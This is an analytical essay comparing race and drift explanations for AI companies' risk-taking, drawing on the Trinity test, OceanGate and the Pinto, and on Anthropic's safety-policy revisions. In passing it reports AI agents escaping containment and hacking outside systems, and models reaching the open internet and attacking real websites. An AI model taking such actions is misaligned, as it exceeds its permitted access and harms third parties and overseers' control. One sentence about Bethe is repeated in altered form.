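In some circumstances, self-interest could lead states to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause. As in the two-company game, racing stops being worthwhile once the harm from catastrophe is large enough relative to the benefit of winning. If the harm is very large, both states pause. If it is small and the states are almost level, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the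 other to pause too, or the leading state may pause while the one behind tries to overtake it. A pause becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

States act on the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that this perceived cost is rising. If they are right, company leaders' own warnings may help make a pause possible.

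In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue, without a formal model, that a race exposes a country to the risks that its rival wins, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of AI. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because its public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest it. American technology companies have done much to spread the idea of a race, and China may feel forced to join one if the idea takes hold. In that case, a company that cites Chinese competition as its reason for going fast would be helping to create that competition.

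### Simulating the migration model

The simulations of Rasmussen's model use system dynamics, a method for studying how quantities affect one another over time through feedback. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* (Morrison and Wears, 2021) simulates an organization under pressure to perform better, which drifts until it is "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure.

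*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) adapts this simulation to shipping companies, which have managers on shore and crews at sea. The main variable is the operating point, which represents how safely the company is working at a given moment. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) had used this idea to explain accidents in hospitals. In the simulation, safety pressure pushes the operating point up and efficiency pressure pushes it down. Occasionally, an "excursion" takes the work closer to danger than usual.

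The simulation has two safety limits. The real one is unknown until there is an accident, so the company works with an estimate, the marginal boundary, which includes some room for error. When an excursion crosses the marginal boundary without an accident, safety pressure jumps and the work becomes safer for a while. But managers also conclude that the excursion was acceptable, and they lower the marginal boundary. Normal work now seems further from the limit, so safety pressure weakens and the operating point sinks.

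Efficiency follows a similar loop, because a company that has operated at lower cost without an accident comes to expect that lower cost. Efficiency pressure also gives the crew more work, so they take shortcuts, often without telling the managers on shore, and the excursions become larger. Safety pressure makes excursions smaller, but not always by enough. When an excursion crosses the real boundary, the simulation records an accident.

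To find out how much managers' knowledge matters, Nizar and colleagues compared managers who could see the crew's real excursions with managers who could see only part of them. They ran each version 100 times for each length of time.

| Simulated period | Average accidents, managers see only part | Average accidents, managers see the real excursions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 |
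| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 |

Better information prevented about 40 percent of the accidents in the longer runs. But the informed managers still averaged one accident every four years in the one-year runs and about one every two years over fifteen years. A shipping company might survive accidents at that rate, but there would be no second accident if the first were an AI catastrophe.

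The model's quantities have no real units, and the researchers tested it only under extreme conditions, so these numbers are not forecasts for ships or anything else. The researchers also assumed that managers who see more will use what they see when balancing safety against efficiency, so the simulation has no manager who sees the shortcuts and decides to ignore them. The informed managers also differ from a chief executive who announces a high p(doom) but never hears about a shortened test.

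Marais (2005) similarly concludes in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that making managers more aware of the trade-off between short-term performance and long-term safety can help them avoid raising the risk "unwittingly". Greater awareness would not help with leaders who already know they are raising the risk.

### How races and drift differ

Both kinds of model need competitive pressure. It comes from the prize in the race models and, in the simulations, from the demand for efficiency, which Rasmussen traced partly to competition. Evidence that competition drives an AI company therefore does not rule out drift. Distinguishing the two explanations requires finding out whether the people cutting back on safety know how much risk they are adding, as players in the race models do and managers in the simulations don't.

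Behavior also tends to change at different speeds in the competition models and the drift simulations. In the two-company game, raising L from 370 to 380 makes both companies switch from fast to careful. In the simulations, exceptions gradually become the standard. But competition can also produce a series of small steps, as in the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe, so such a series isn't proof of drift.

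A company's behavior after its rivals slow down may be more revealing. If the company has drifted, it may keep its shortened safety tests because its staff now regard them as normal.

The remedy for a race is to change what the players gain or lose, for example through a binding agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams. In its charter, OpenAI similarly promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, and to help that project instead. Tan proposes sharing the prize, or making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. To close the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan admits this is impossible when the catastrophe is global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

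Companies could also agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American competition law may discourage such agreements, since the authorities could treat them as agreements to restrict output. He proposes new legislation or official guidance to permit them.

The remedy for drift is to show people where the limits are, which may be particularly difficult in software. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful warning signs are shares of a total, and that standard monitoring methods can confuse a harmless change in these shares with growing risk. For example, if a company doubles its staff and safety work falls from 20 percent of all work to 10 percent, it may be doing as much safety work as before. Software also changes so often that a monitoring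 system can become outdated before the rare event it was meant to detect occurs.

A remedy for either racing or drift can fail against the other problem. Companies might sign an agreement to be careful and then drift away from it in their daily work. Greater openness can help against drift, but it can intensify a race if companies reveal how close they are to each other. Outside evaluators could reduce this conflict by publishing safety lapses while keeping details of companies' capabilities private.

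### What the models cannot show about real leaders

A game-theoretic model can show why informed people could race, but not whether Amodei, Altman or Musk races for those reasons. Nobody has measured how they weigh catastrophe against winning, and their companies' investors, directors and staff may weigh them differently. The models also treat the choice between caution and speed as a single decision, whereas a real company makes thousands of decisions and can change course.

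The race models are also too flexible, because some combination of g, d and L will make almost any behaviour look rational. If a company races, one can suppose that its leader puts L low. If the leader clearly dreads catastrophe, one can suppose instead that d is zero or negative, because the leader thinks that holding back would achieve nothing or make matters worse. The behaviour alone therefore can't show which combination is true.

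The leaders' public estimates do little to settle this, because they are estimates of total risk, not of d or L. To test the benevolent explanation, researchers would need leaders to estimate their own company's effect on the risk and to say in advance what evidence would change that estimate.

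## Other industries in which the danger was known beforehand

Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, reportedly named the level of risk at which he would have stopped, which Amodei, Altman and Musk have not done. The bomb project, the loss of the *Titan* submersible in 2023 and the Ford Pinto car of the 1970s all involved dangers that somebody knew about beforehand. These cases help show what deliberate risk-taking looks like and whether drift can go on alongside it.

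### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. Very light atoms can also release energy by fusing together, but only at enormous temperatures like those the bomb would produce. Nautilus recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, raised with Compton the possibility that one explosion might start a fusion reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air, which might then spread around the planet.

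Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The reaction would spread only if fusion heated the surrounding gas faster than the gas radiated its energy away, and they could estimate both rates. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates Oppenheimer's worry to 1942 or earlier. Several scientists then did the calculations and found that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

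The project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later told the journalist John Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not burn. His only worry that day was that the initiator, which he had helped design, might not work.

Compton's recollection was more dramatic. In a 1959 magazine interview, he told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. In the usual retelling, he would have abandoned the bomb if the calculated odds of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million, and they were slightly lower.

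The figure of three in a million is doubtful, though the evidence that the physicists did the calculations is much stronger. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller, and describes it as a calculated result, not a limit. Another version of the article, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, says only that Compton "allegedly" said this. The number comes from one interview, 14 years after the test. There is also a conceptual problem, because comparing two rates of energy flow shows whether the reaction would spread, not how probable it is. Three in a million could at most have expressed how likely the physicists were to be wrong, and they could not have calculated that from nuclear data.

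Even so, Musk's estimate of the risk from AI is about 67,000 times Compton's reported limit of three in a million. Musk has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 20 percent, according to *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025). Compton's limit amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, given the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, while Musk's estimate amounts to 1.6 billion, given today's population of eight billion.

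The bigger difference is that the physicists in 1945 based their decision on a calculation. Other physicists could check it, and an unfavorable result would have given them a specific reason to cancel the test. Musk's 20 percent estimate does not come from a calculation that someone could redo. The hazard may be too poorly defined for one, but a company that can't calculate the risk has less reason to proceed than the physicists had.

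Compton later said he had thought a Nazi victory preferable to a real chance of extinction. Amodei treats the equivalent dangers as something to balance. In 2025 he said that building too fast risked losing control of AI, while "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win", as Pillay reports. Compton's ranking did not matter much in the end, because the calculations were reassuring and Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

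A small group working in secret made the decision, and the public learned of the question only after the war. There is little sign of drift in what the group did. Bethe's calm on the day cannot have come from a run of harmless explosions, because there had not been any. In that respect it differed from the fading of fear that Vaughan found at NASA.

No harmless explosions had come before that day, so they cannot explain Bethe's calm, even though it might look like the fading of fear that Vaughan found at NASA.

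### What OceanGate's chief executive declared

Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of the American company OceanGate, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Deep-diving submersibles usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium. The hull of Rush's *Titan* was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush, who was piloting it, and the four people with him.

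In a 2021 CBS interview quoted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush said openly, "I've broken some rules to make this." He meant the outside checks that other builders accept, and he claimed that classification societies held back innovation. OceanGate had an earlier submersible classed and registered. After officials blocked its plans to carry paying passengers, it began calling them "mission specialists", and it never registered or certified *Titan* anywhere. The investigators called this a deliberate strategy. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist testified that he had warned Rush in 2017 that the planned dives would be illegal, and that Rush said he would operate in international waters and would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

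The best evidence of deliberate choice is Rush's own recording of a two-hour meeting. In January 2018, his director of marine operations listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the hull. In the meeting, Rush said he had hired the man for his careful approach to safety but now wanted a "fundamentally opposite" approach. He added that he would not force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired the director four days later.

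Amodei openly accepts danger, whereas Rush admitted breaking rules but presented the submersible as safe. OceanGate's count of *Titan*'s dives included 49 made with an earlier hull that it had scrapped. Before the new hull carried passengers to the *Titanic*, it had made only 11 test dives in open water, none below 170 metres, although it had survived four pressure-tank tests at simulated depths greater than the wreck's. Passengers signed waivers that mentioned death and called the vessel experimental, but OceanGate discussed the terms in detail only after they had paid and travelled to the port. They knew that diving was dangerous in general but knew much less about this hull.

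Rush's willingness to pilot *Titan* is strong evidence that he believed in it. It also shows that a leader's sincerity and his own exposure to the danger do little to protect anyone else.

### Warning signs between dives

OceanGate did not know how many dives the hull could survive, because it had never tested a full-size one to destruction. It relied instead on acoustic sensors to detect breaking fibres and gauges to measure how the hull deformed. When a sensor had picked up 30 to 50 loud noises during a dive, its bar on the pilot's screen turned yellow, and above 50 it turned red.

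Rush chose these thresholds. *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada in June 2026, found no clear basis for them, since nobody knew how much noise a hull would make before it failed. The count restarted with each dive, so it did not reflect accumulated damage. Returning from the *Titanic* and getting everyone out could take three and a half hours, and nobody had shown that the warning would come that early. OceanGate had explicit limits, as Compton reportedly did, but it had no calculations or experiments to support them. It never cut a dive short because of a warning from the system.

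OceanGate had once acted on warnings. During tests of the first hull in April 2019, an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking and told Rush that a defect might be spreading. The director of engineering refused to approve that year's *Titanic* expedition. Staff found a large crack in May, and OceanGate eventually retired the hull, but it also fired the director of engineering.

On 15 July 2022, as *Titan*, then on its second hull, neared the surface at the end of Dive 80, the people inside heard a loud bang. A new director of engineering noticed a shift in some of the strain readings and told Rush, who decided that the submersible had probably moved in its frame. Staff inspected the outside, but coatings and an inner liner hid most of the hull, and nobody removed the liner. *Titan* dived again four days later, and twice more that season.

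After the accident, engineers plotted the strain readings against depth, whereas OceanGate had plotted them against time. Strain had risen with depth in a straight line before the bang, but after it the line bent in the first 500 metres, which suggests that layers of the hull had separated and were pressing back together as the submersible went down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) listed OceanGate's flawed analysis of this data among the safety issues. The US Coast Guard concluded that the bang was the sound of the layers separating, but the Canadian investigators wrote that, without a thorough inspection at the time, nobody could determine whether the bang had caused the change.

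Rush had said in advance that noise from a hull that had gone quiet would be a warning. OceanGate's own dive log showed that this hull went quiet during the 2021 expedition and became noisy again in 2022, but Rush kept using it.

Much of the rest of what happened at OceanGate resembles Rasmussen's migration. To save time, Rush had the heavy front dome fastened with four bolts instead of 18 until 2021, when the bolts sheared as the crew was lifting *Titan* aboard and the dome fell off. OceanGate left the submersible outdoors for most of a Newfoundland winter and did not buy a protective cover it was offered for $1,750. In 2023 it hired a cheaper support ship that had to tow *Titan*, which made inspections at sea very difficult. The company was short of money, and Rush had lent it $1.85 million in a year. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate had given more weight in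 its decisions to measurable savings than to less tangible losses of safety, much as Dekker found at Alaska Airlines.

### How the choice made room for drift

Rush's declared beliefs and the gradual acceptance of warning signs were connected. By July 2022, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, nobody aboard the support ship with authority over the submersible's safety had the expertise to interpret the strain data. People who might have had it had left, some because Rush fired them or they met resistance when they raised concerns. The Canadian investigators thought that by 2023 the company probably no longer knew enough to understand what it was missing. Rush's choice to do without people who disagreed with him later left him less able to see how much risk he was taking.

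The two inquiries explain Rush's conduct differently. The Coast Guard's investigators wrote of "willful" non-compliance and would have recommended referring him to prosecutors if he had survived. The Canadian investigators wrote of groupthink and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports one's existing beliefs. The difference is partly due to their roles, since the Canadian board does not assign fault, while the American one had to look for evidence of crimes. The Coast Guard's investigators also wrote that OceanGate had "either not reviewed, misunderstood, or willfully ignored" the readings from 2022, which would fit drift if the company misunderstood them and deliberate choice if it willfully ignored them.

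Hindsight makes the readings look clearer than they were. Good Morning America's *NTSB engineer says Titan submersible's carbon-fiber hull showed 'anomalies'* reports testimony by Phil Brooks, OceanGate's former engineering director, that nothing "really seemed out of the ordinary" after the bang. An NTSB engineer conceded at the same hearing that whether anyone could discern the change in the graphs was "a matter of opinion". But Rush could tell without the graphs that his hull was experimental, that the bang was unexplained and that there had been no proper inspection, so his failure to investigate is harder to excuse than his misreading of the data.

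### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small, cheap car first sold in 1970, is the textbook case of a company weighing lives against money. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. In the popular story, made famous by the 1977 magazine article "Pinto Madness", Ford's managers knew this but left the car unchanged because they calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than fixing it.

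A Ford document from 1973 does contain such a calculation. It assumes that safer fuel systems would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each; 180 serious burn injuries, at $67,000 each; and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, at $700 each. The total benefit is about $49.5 million. The improvement would cost $11 per vehicle for 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million, which is more than the benefit.

Ford prepared the calculation to argue against a proposed federal regulation on fuel leaks in rollovers, not to decide whether to fix the Pinto. It covered cars and light trucks across the American market and used a value for a life that the regulator had published. The Pinto had by then been on sale for about three years, so this can't be the calculation behind the car's design. The document does show that Ford was willing to argue about safety in these terms.

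Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, re-examined the case using original documents and interviews. They argue that there never was a "decision" to market an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was a routine outcome of separate parts of Ford each doing its own work. In their view, the popular story wrongly focuses on decision-makers inside one company and leaves out the organization, the industry and the law around them. Their account is similar to Vaughan's correction of the *Challenger* story and Rasmussen's description of Zeebrugge.

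Some people at Ford had the relevant facts, even though there was no single decision. The company's own crash tests had shown before the launch that the tank could leak when something struck the car from behind. No federal standard covered such collisions at the time, so a leak did not mean that the car had failed a legal requirement, and the people who knew about it did not necessarily have a reason to treat it as a warning. Ford did not tell the people who bought the car. Lee and Ermann's account changes the explanation more than it changes Ford's responsibility. It also matters for prevention, because even a large fine will do little if no manager is calculating whether the risk is worth taking.

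### Mistaking one for the other

People who read about the Pinto saw a deliberate choice where Lee and Ermann found routine. People could make either that mistake or the opposite one about OceanGate. After watching Rush's CBS interview, they could easily conclude that his defiance explained the whole accident, and never ask about bolts, winter storage or how the staff plotted their data. If they read only about those details, they might blame a poor safety culture and overlook Rush, who fired its critics.

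AI leaders who speak openly about catastrophe could have a similar effect on outsiders. Their statements explain a company's risk-taking so readily that few people may ask whether the risks have grown since. Rush's recording and the dive logs were useful because they showed what he heard, when he heard it and what happened to the people who told him, which interviews with him could not have shown.

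These cases make a useful contrast, but they aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often choice and drift occur together. Two of them are famous because people died, and other founders may have broken similar rules without an accident. OceanGate was also tiny compared with a frontier AI developer. Rush was its chief executive, main pilot and, in practice, safety officer, so his beliefs affected daily work more directly than Amodei's or Altman's probably can.

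The scale of the danger differs too. *Titan* endangered the people who boarded it, and the Pinto mainly endangered the people who rode in it. Others could stay out of the submersible or buy a different car, and governments could investigate afterwards and change the rules. Nobody could have avoided the danger if the atmosphere had ignited. Of the three dangers, only that one was as large as the catastrophe AI leaders describe, and the physicists who faced it could calculate beforehand whether it would happen.

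## What AI companies have done, and what insiders report

OceanGate's recordings and dive logs became public because five people had died. No comparable disaster has made an AI company's internal records public, so outsiders have to rely on the rules and reports these companies publish and on what their staff are willing to say. The four explanations lead to different expectations about this material.

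| Question | If drift is right | If conviction is right | If competition is right | If ideology is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do safety rules loosen? | In small steps that nobody adds up, often in practice before on paper | By announced decisions, for reasons drawn from safety evidence | By announced decisions, when rivals advance or seem about to | By announced decisions that rest on the same fixed beliefs |
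| Do uneventful releases lower the standard of proof? | Yes, without anyone deciding that they should | Only as far as the releases are informative | Only when a rival is close | It makes little difference, since leaders never asked for much proof |
| Do warnings change plans? | Rarely, because staff explain each one as a local problem | Yes, even at a commercial cost | Only if rivals respond too | They change how fast the company builds, never whether it builds |
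| Would leaders slow down if rivals did? | Not automatically, since shortened routines have become normal | Only if slowing down seemed safer | Yes | They might slow down but would not stop |

An announced change to the rules counts against drift but fits the other three explanations, so the company's reasons and timing matter as well.

### The fullest case for drift

Barkett and colleagues' September 2026 paper is the most thorough attempt to apply normalization of deviance to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms from *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, then look for each one in AI development.

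One is production pressure, which turns safety work into an obstacle until the people urging caution have to prove their case. Boeing came under this pressure when its rival Airbus announced a new model, and it modified the old 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. Engineers then gave more and more authority to a program that could push the plane's nose down, and let it depend on a single sensor. At each step, somebody judged the change acceptable. For AI, Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on other writers' analyses of the race between companies and between countries. These analyses are good evidence of pressure, but they don't show that it changed any particular safety decision.

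Another mechanism is false assurance from prior success, in which people take an uneventful release as proof that the model and its tests were sound. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped containment and broke into other organizations' systems.

The third is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small anomalies informally, so the people who could have acted on them never found out. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety researchers at AI companies may be similarly cut off from decisions about releases. They cite the public accounts of Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI, and write that several such accounts describe standards eroding as one release after another caused no visible harm. These accounts are their most direct evidence of drift, though people who resign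 in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

Finally, Barkett and colleagues describe an erosion of independent oversight, which they think may be the most advanced of the mechanisms in AI. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and AI developers likewise write, run and enforce their own safety tests. But "erosion" seems the wrong word, because AI developers have certified themselves from the start and never had a strong regulator.

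The paper says little about leaders who state the risk openly. It mentions, as a limitation, that several laboratories are among the "most prominent public chroniclers" of the dangers they create, and that talking about safety is part of some companies' commercial identity. But its model is the *Challenger* team, who thought the launch was safe, and it does not discuss a chief executive who gives odds of catastrophe and carries on.

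Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and propose ways to test it. One is to compare successive versions of a company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. If the company is normalizing danger, the language should become more permissive and the clauses about competitors more entrenched. If it is learning, the thresholds should become more precise or stricter. Anthropic is the easiest company to test this way because it has published at least nine versions of its framework.

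### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards Anthropic planned to adopt regardless of its rivals from those it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

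Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the most demanding safeguards, such as protection against the best-equipped state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build alone.

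Anthropic also gave up the promise partly because of competition. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic explained that if a careful developer paused while careless ones went on, the careless ones would set the pace. But it admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do.

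Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to dramatically accelerate research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its serious competitors can make such a case for their own models, it will delay until it can too. The policy requires no delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, although the game-theoretic models predict the greatest danger in that situation.

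Anthropic made this change deliberately. Under the policy, the chief executive and another senior official propose revisions and the board approves them. Anthropic also wrote down what it was giving up. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve the decision. This would leave a record of people in authority weighing a known risk against the reasons for accepting it, the kind of record that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find.

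Barkett and colleagues' test for distinguishing learning from normalization gives a mixed result. Ambiguous test results are safety information, which suggests learning, but the new clauses about competitors are what they would expect from normalization. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely simply think it broke its word.

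Other companies had already given themselves similar flexibility. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would fully protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Competition can explain why three rivals made similar allowances for what the others do. Such clauses may also have become normal across the industry, as price-fixing did among the equipment makers Vaughan discusses.

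### Small revisions and unnoticed lapses

Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions look more like drift. In October 2024 it allowed six months of accumulated improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. It also relaxed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently. A model that reached it would now undergo more tests, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Alaska Airlines similarly lengthened its greasing intervals in a series of individually reasonable steps.

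Anthropic published these changes with reasons, and some of its other revisions made the policy stricter. The 2024 version required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. The 2026 version added regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. But the policy's changelog compares each version only with the one before it, so readers have to combine the entries to see how much the rules have changed since 2023. The revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic issued four versions in the first 29 months and then, by the dates it lists, four more between February and May 2026. Another followed in July.

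The best evidence of drift comes from daily practice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It then revised its assessment of that risk, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blogger's reading of the disclosure.

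In a larger lapse, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. Anthropic's report also describes agents that worked without monitoring or restrictions and could reach sensitive resources. The pattern fits Rasmussen's account, since a safeguard can be missing for months without harm while the others hold.

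These lapses may not be drift in the full sense, because a filter can fail through a simple mistake. To show drift, an investigator would have to find that cost or workload had weakened the checks, or that staff had seen warning signs and come to accept them. The published accounts don't establish whether either happened.

Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic described them in a 186-page report. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that the company disclosed so many. He reports that Musk has said xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If xAI had a similar eleven-month gap, outsiders would probably not hear of it, so Anthropic's longer list of known failures does not mean it is more careless.

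### The threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the wording in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

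In a review published in May, the testing nonprofit METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The case resembles the borderline wear reading at Alaska Airlines, but unlike the mechanics there, Anthropic recorded its doubt in writing and showed it to an outside reviewer.

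In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, drew on almost three months of access to internal data and staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up.

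That week, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

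This sequence fits deliberate judgement better than normalization, since people inside the company knew how close the figure was and chose how to describe it. They may have chosen cautiously, because waiting for proof that the rate had doubled would have delayed the announcement. Anthropic's policy before February barred it from training or releasing such a model without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it must instead have an outside expert review its risk report, improve its security and keep fuller records of its AI development, and whether it must also delay depends on its rivals. Mowshowitz expects any leading company that technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find some other way around it. Anthropic did not do that in November, but it had already weakened the requirements that crossing the threshold would trigger.

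### What insiders report

Most of the engineers who approved the *Challenger* launch expected no catastrophe, and the one who feared it kept quiet. Staff at AI companies speak far more freely about the dangers they see. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

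These statements are strong evidence of what two well-placed people believe. Coxon worked on the early stage of training that gives models most of their knowledge, and he quit his job. Hubinger's estimate is unusual because he still works at the company. Neither statement describes how anyone decided to release a particular model, so we can't tell from them whether a safety standard slipped.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Someone in Robinson's position would have seen how the company turned test results into public assurances, so his testimony could be direct evidence about drift. But his criticism of the whole culture is too general to serve as that evidence, and investigators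 would learn more from a description of one report that changed under pressure.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the most extensive account of staff opinion, but also the hardest to check because it draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

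Several employees complained that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is close to structural secrecy, since it suggests that knowledge of the risks isn't reaching the top of the hierarchy. Others feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which implies that the executives understand the danger. Both complaints could be true of different executives. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was relaying one person's grievance. But worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter, so the article can't show how common these concerns are.

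Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied that staff were worried.

In the same month, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision about pausing. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, ranging from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress. Most had no access to Anthropic's records, so the statement is better evidence of lost trust in the company than of what happens inside it.

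This testimony rules out the simplest version of the drift explanation, in which nobody in the company sees the danger. Drift could still occur if people see the danger and talk about it constantly, but come to regard such talk as a normal part of the job. Hubinger's estimate would once have been startling from a company's own head of alignment research. If people stopped being startled and the work went on as before, that would be a kind of normalization.

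### What has slowed down

By November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for limits on the pace of AI. Mills reports that Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. According to Amodei, the industry-wide steps advocated in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were similar to those he had proposed.

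The companies have also taken some measures of their own. The table draws on Mills, OpenAI's statement about its training pause, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Company | Measure | Limits of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities | Affected the release of one model |
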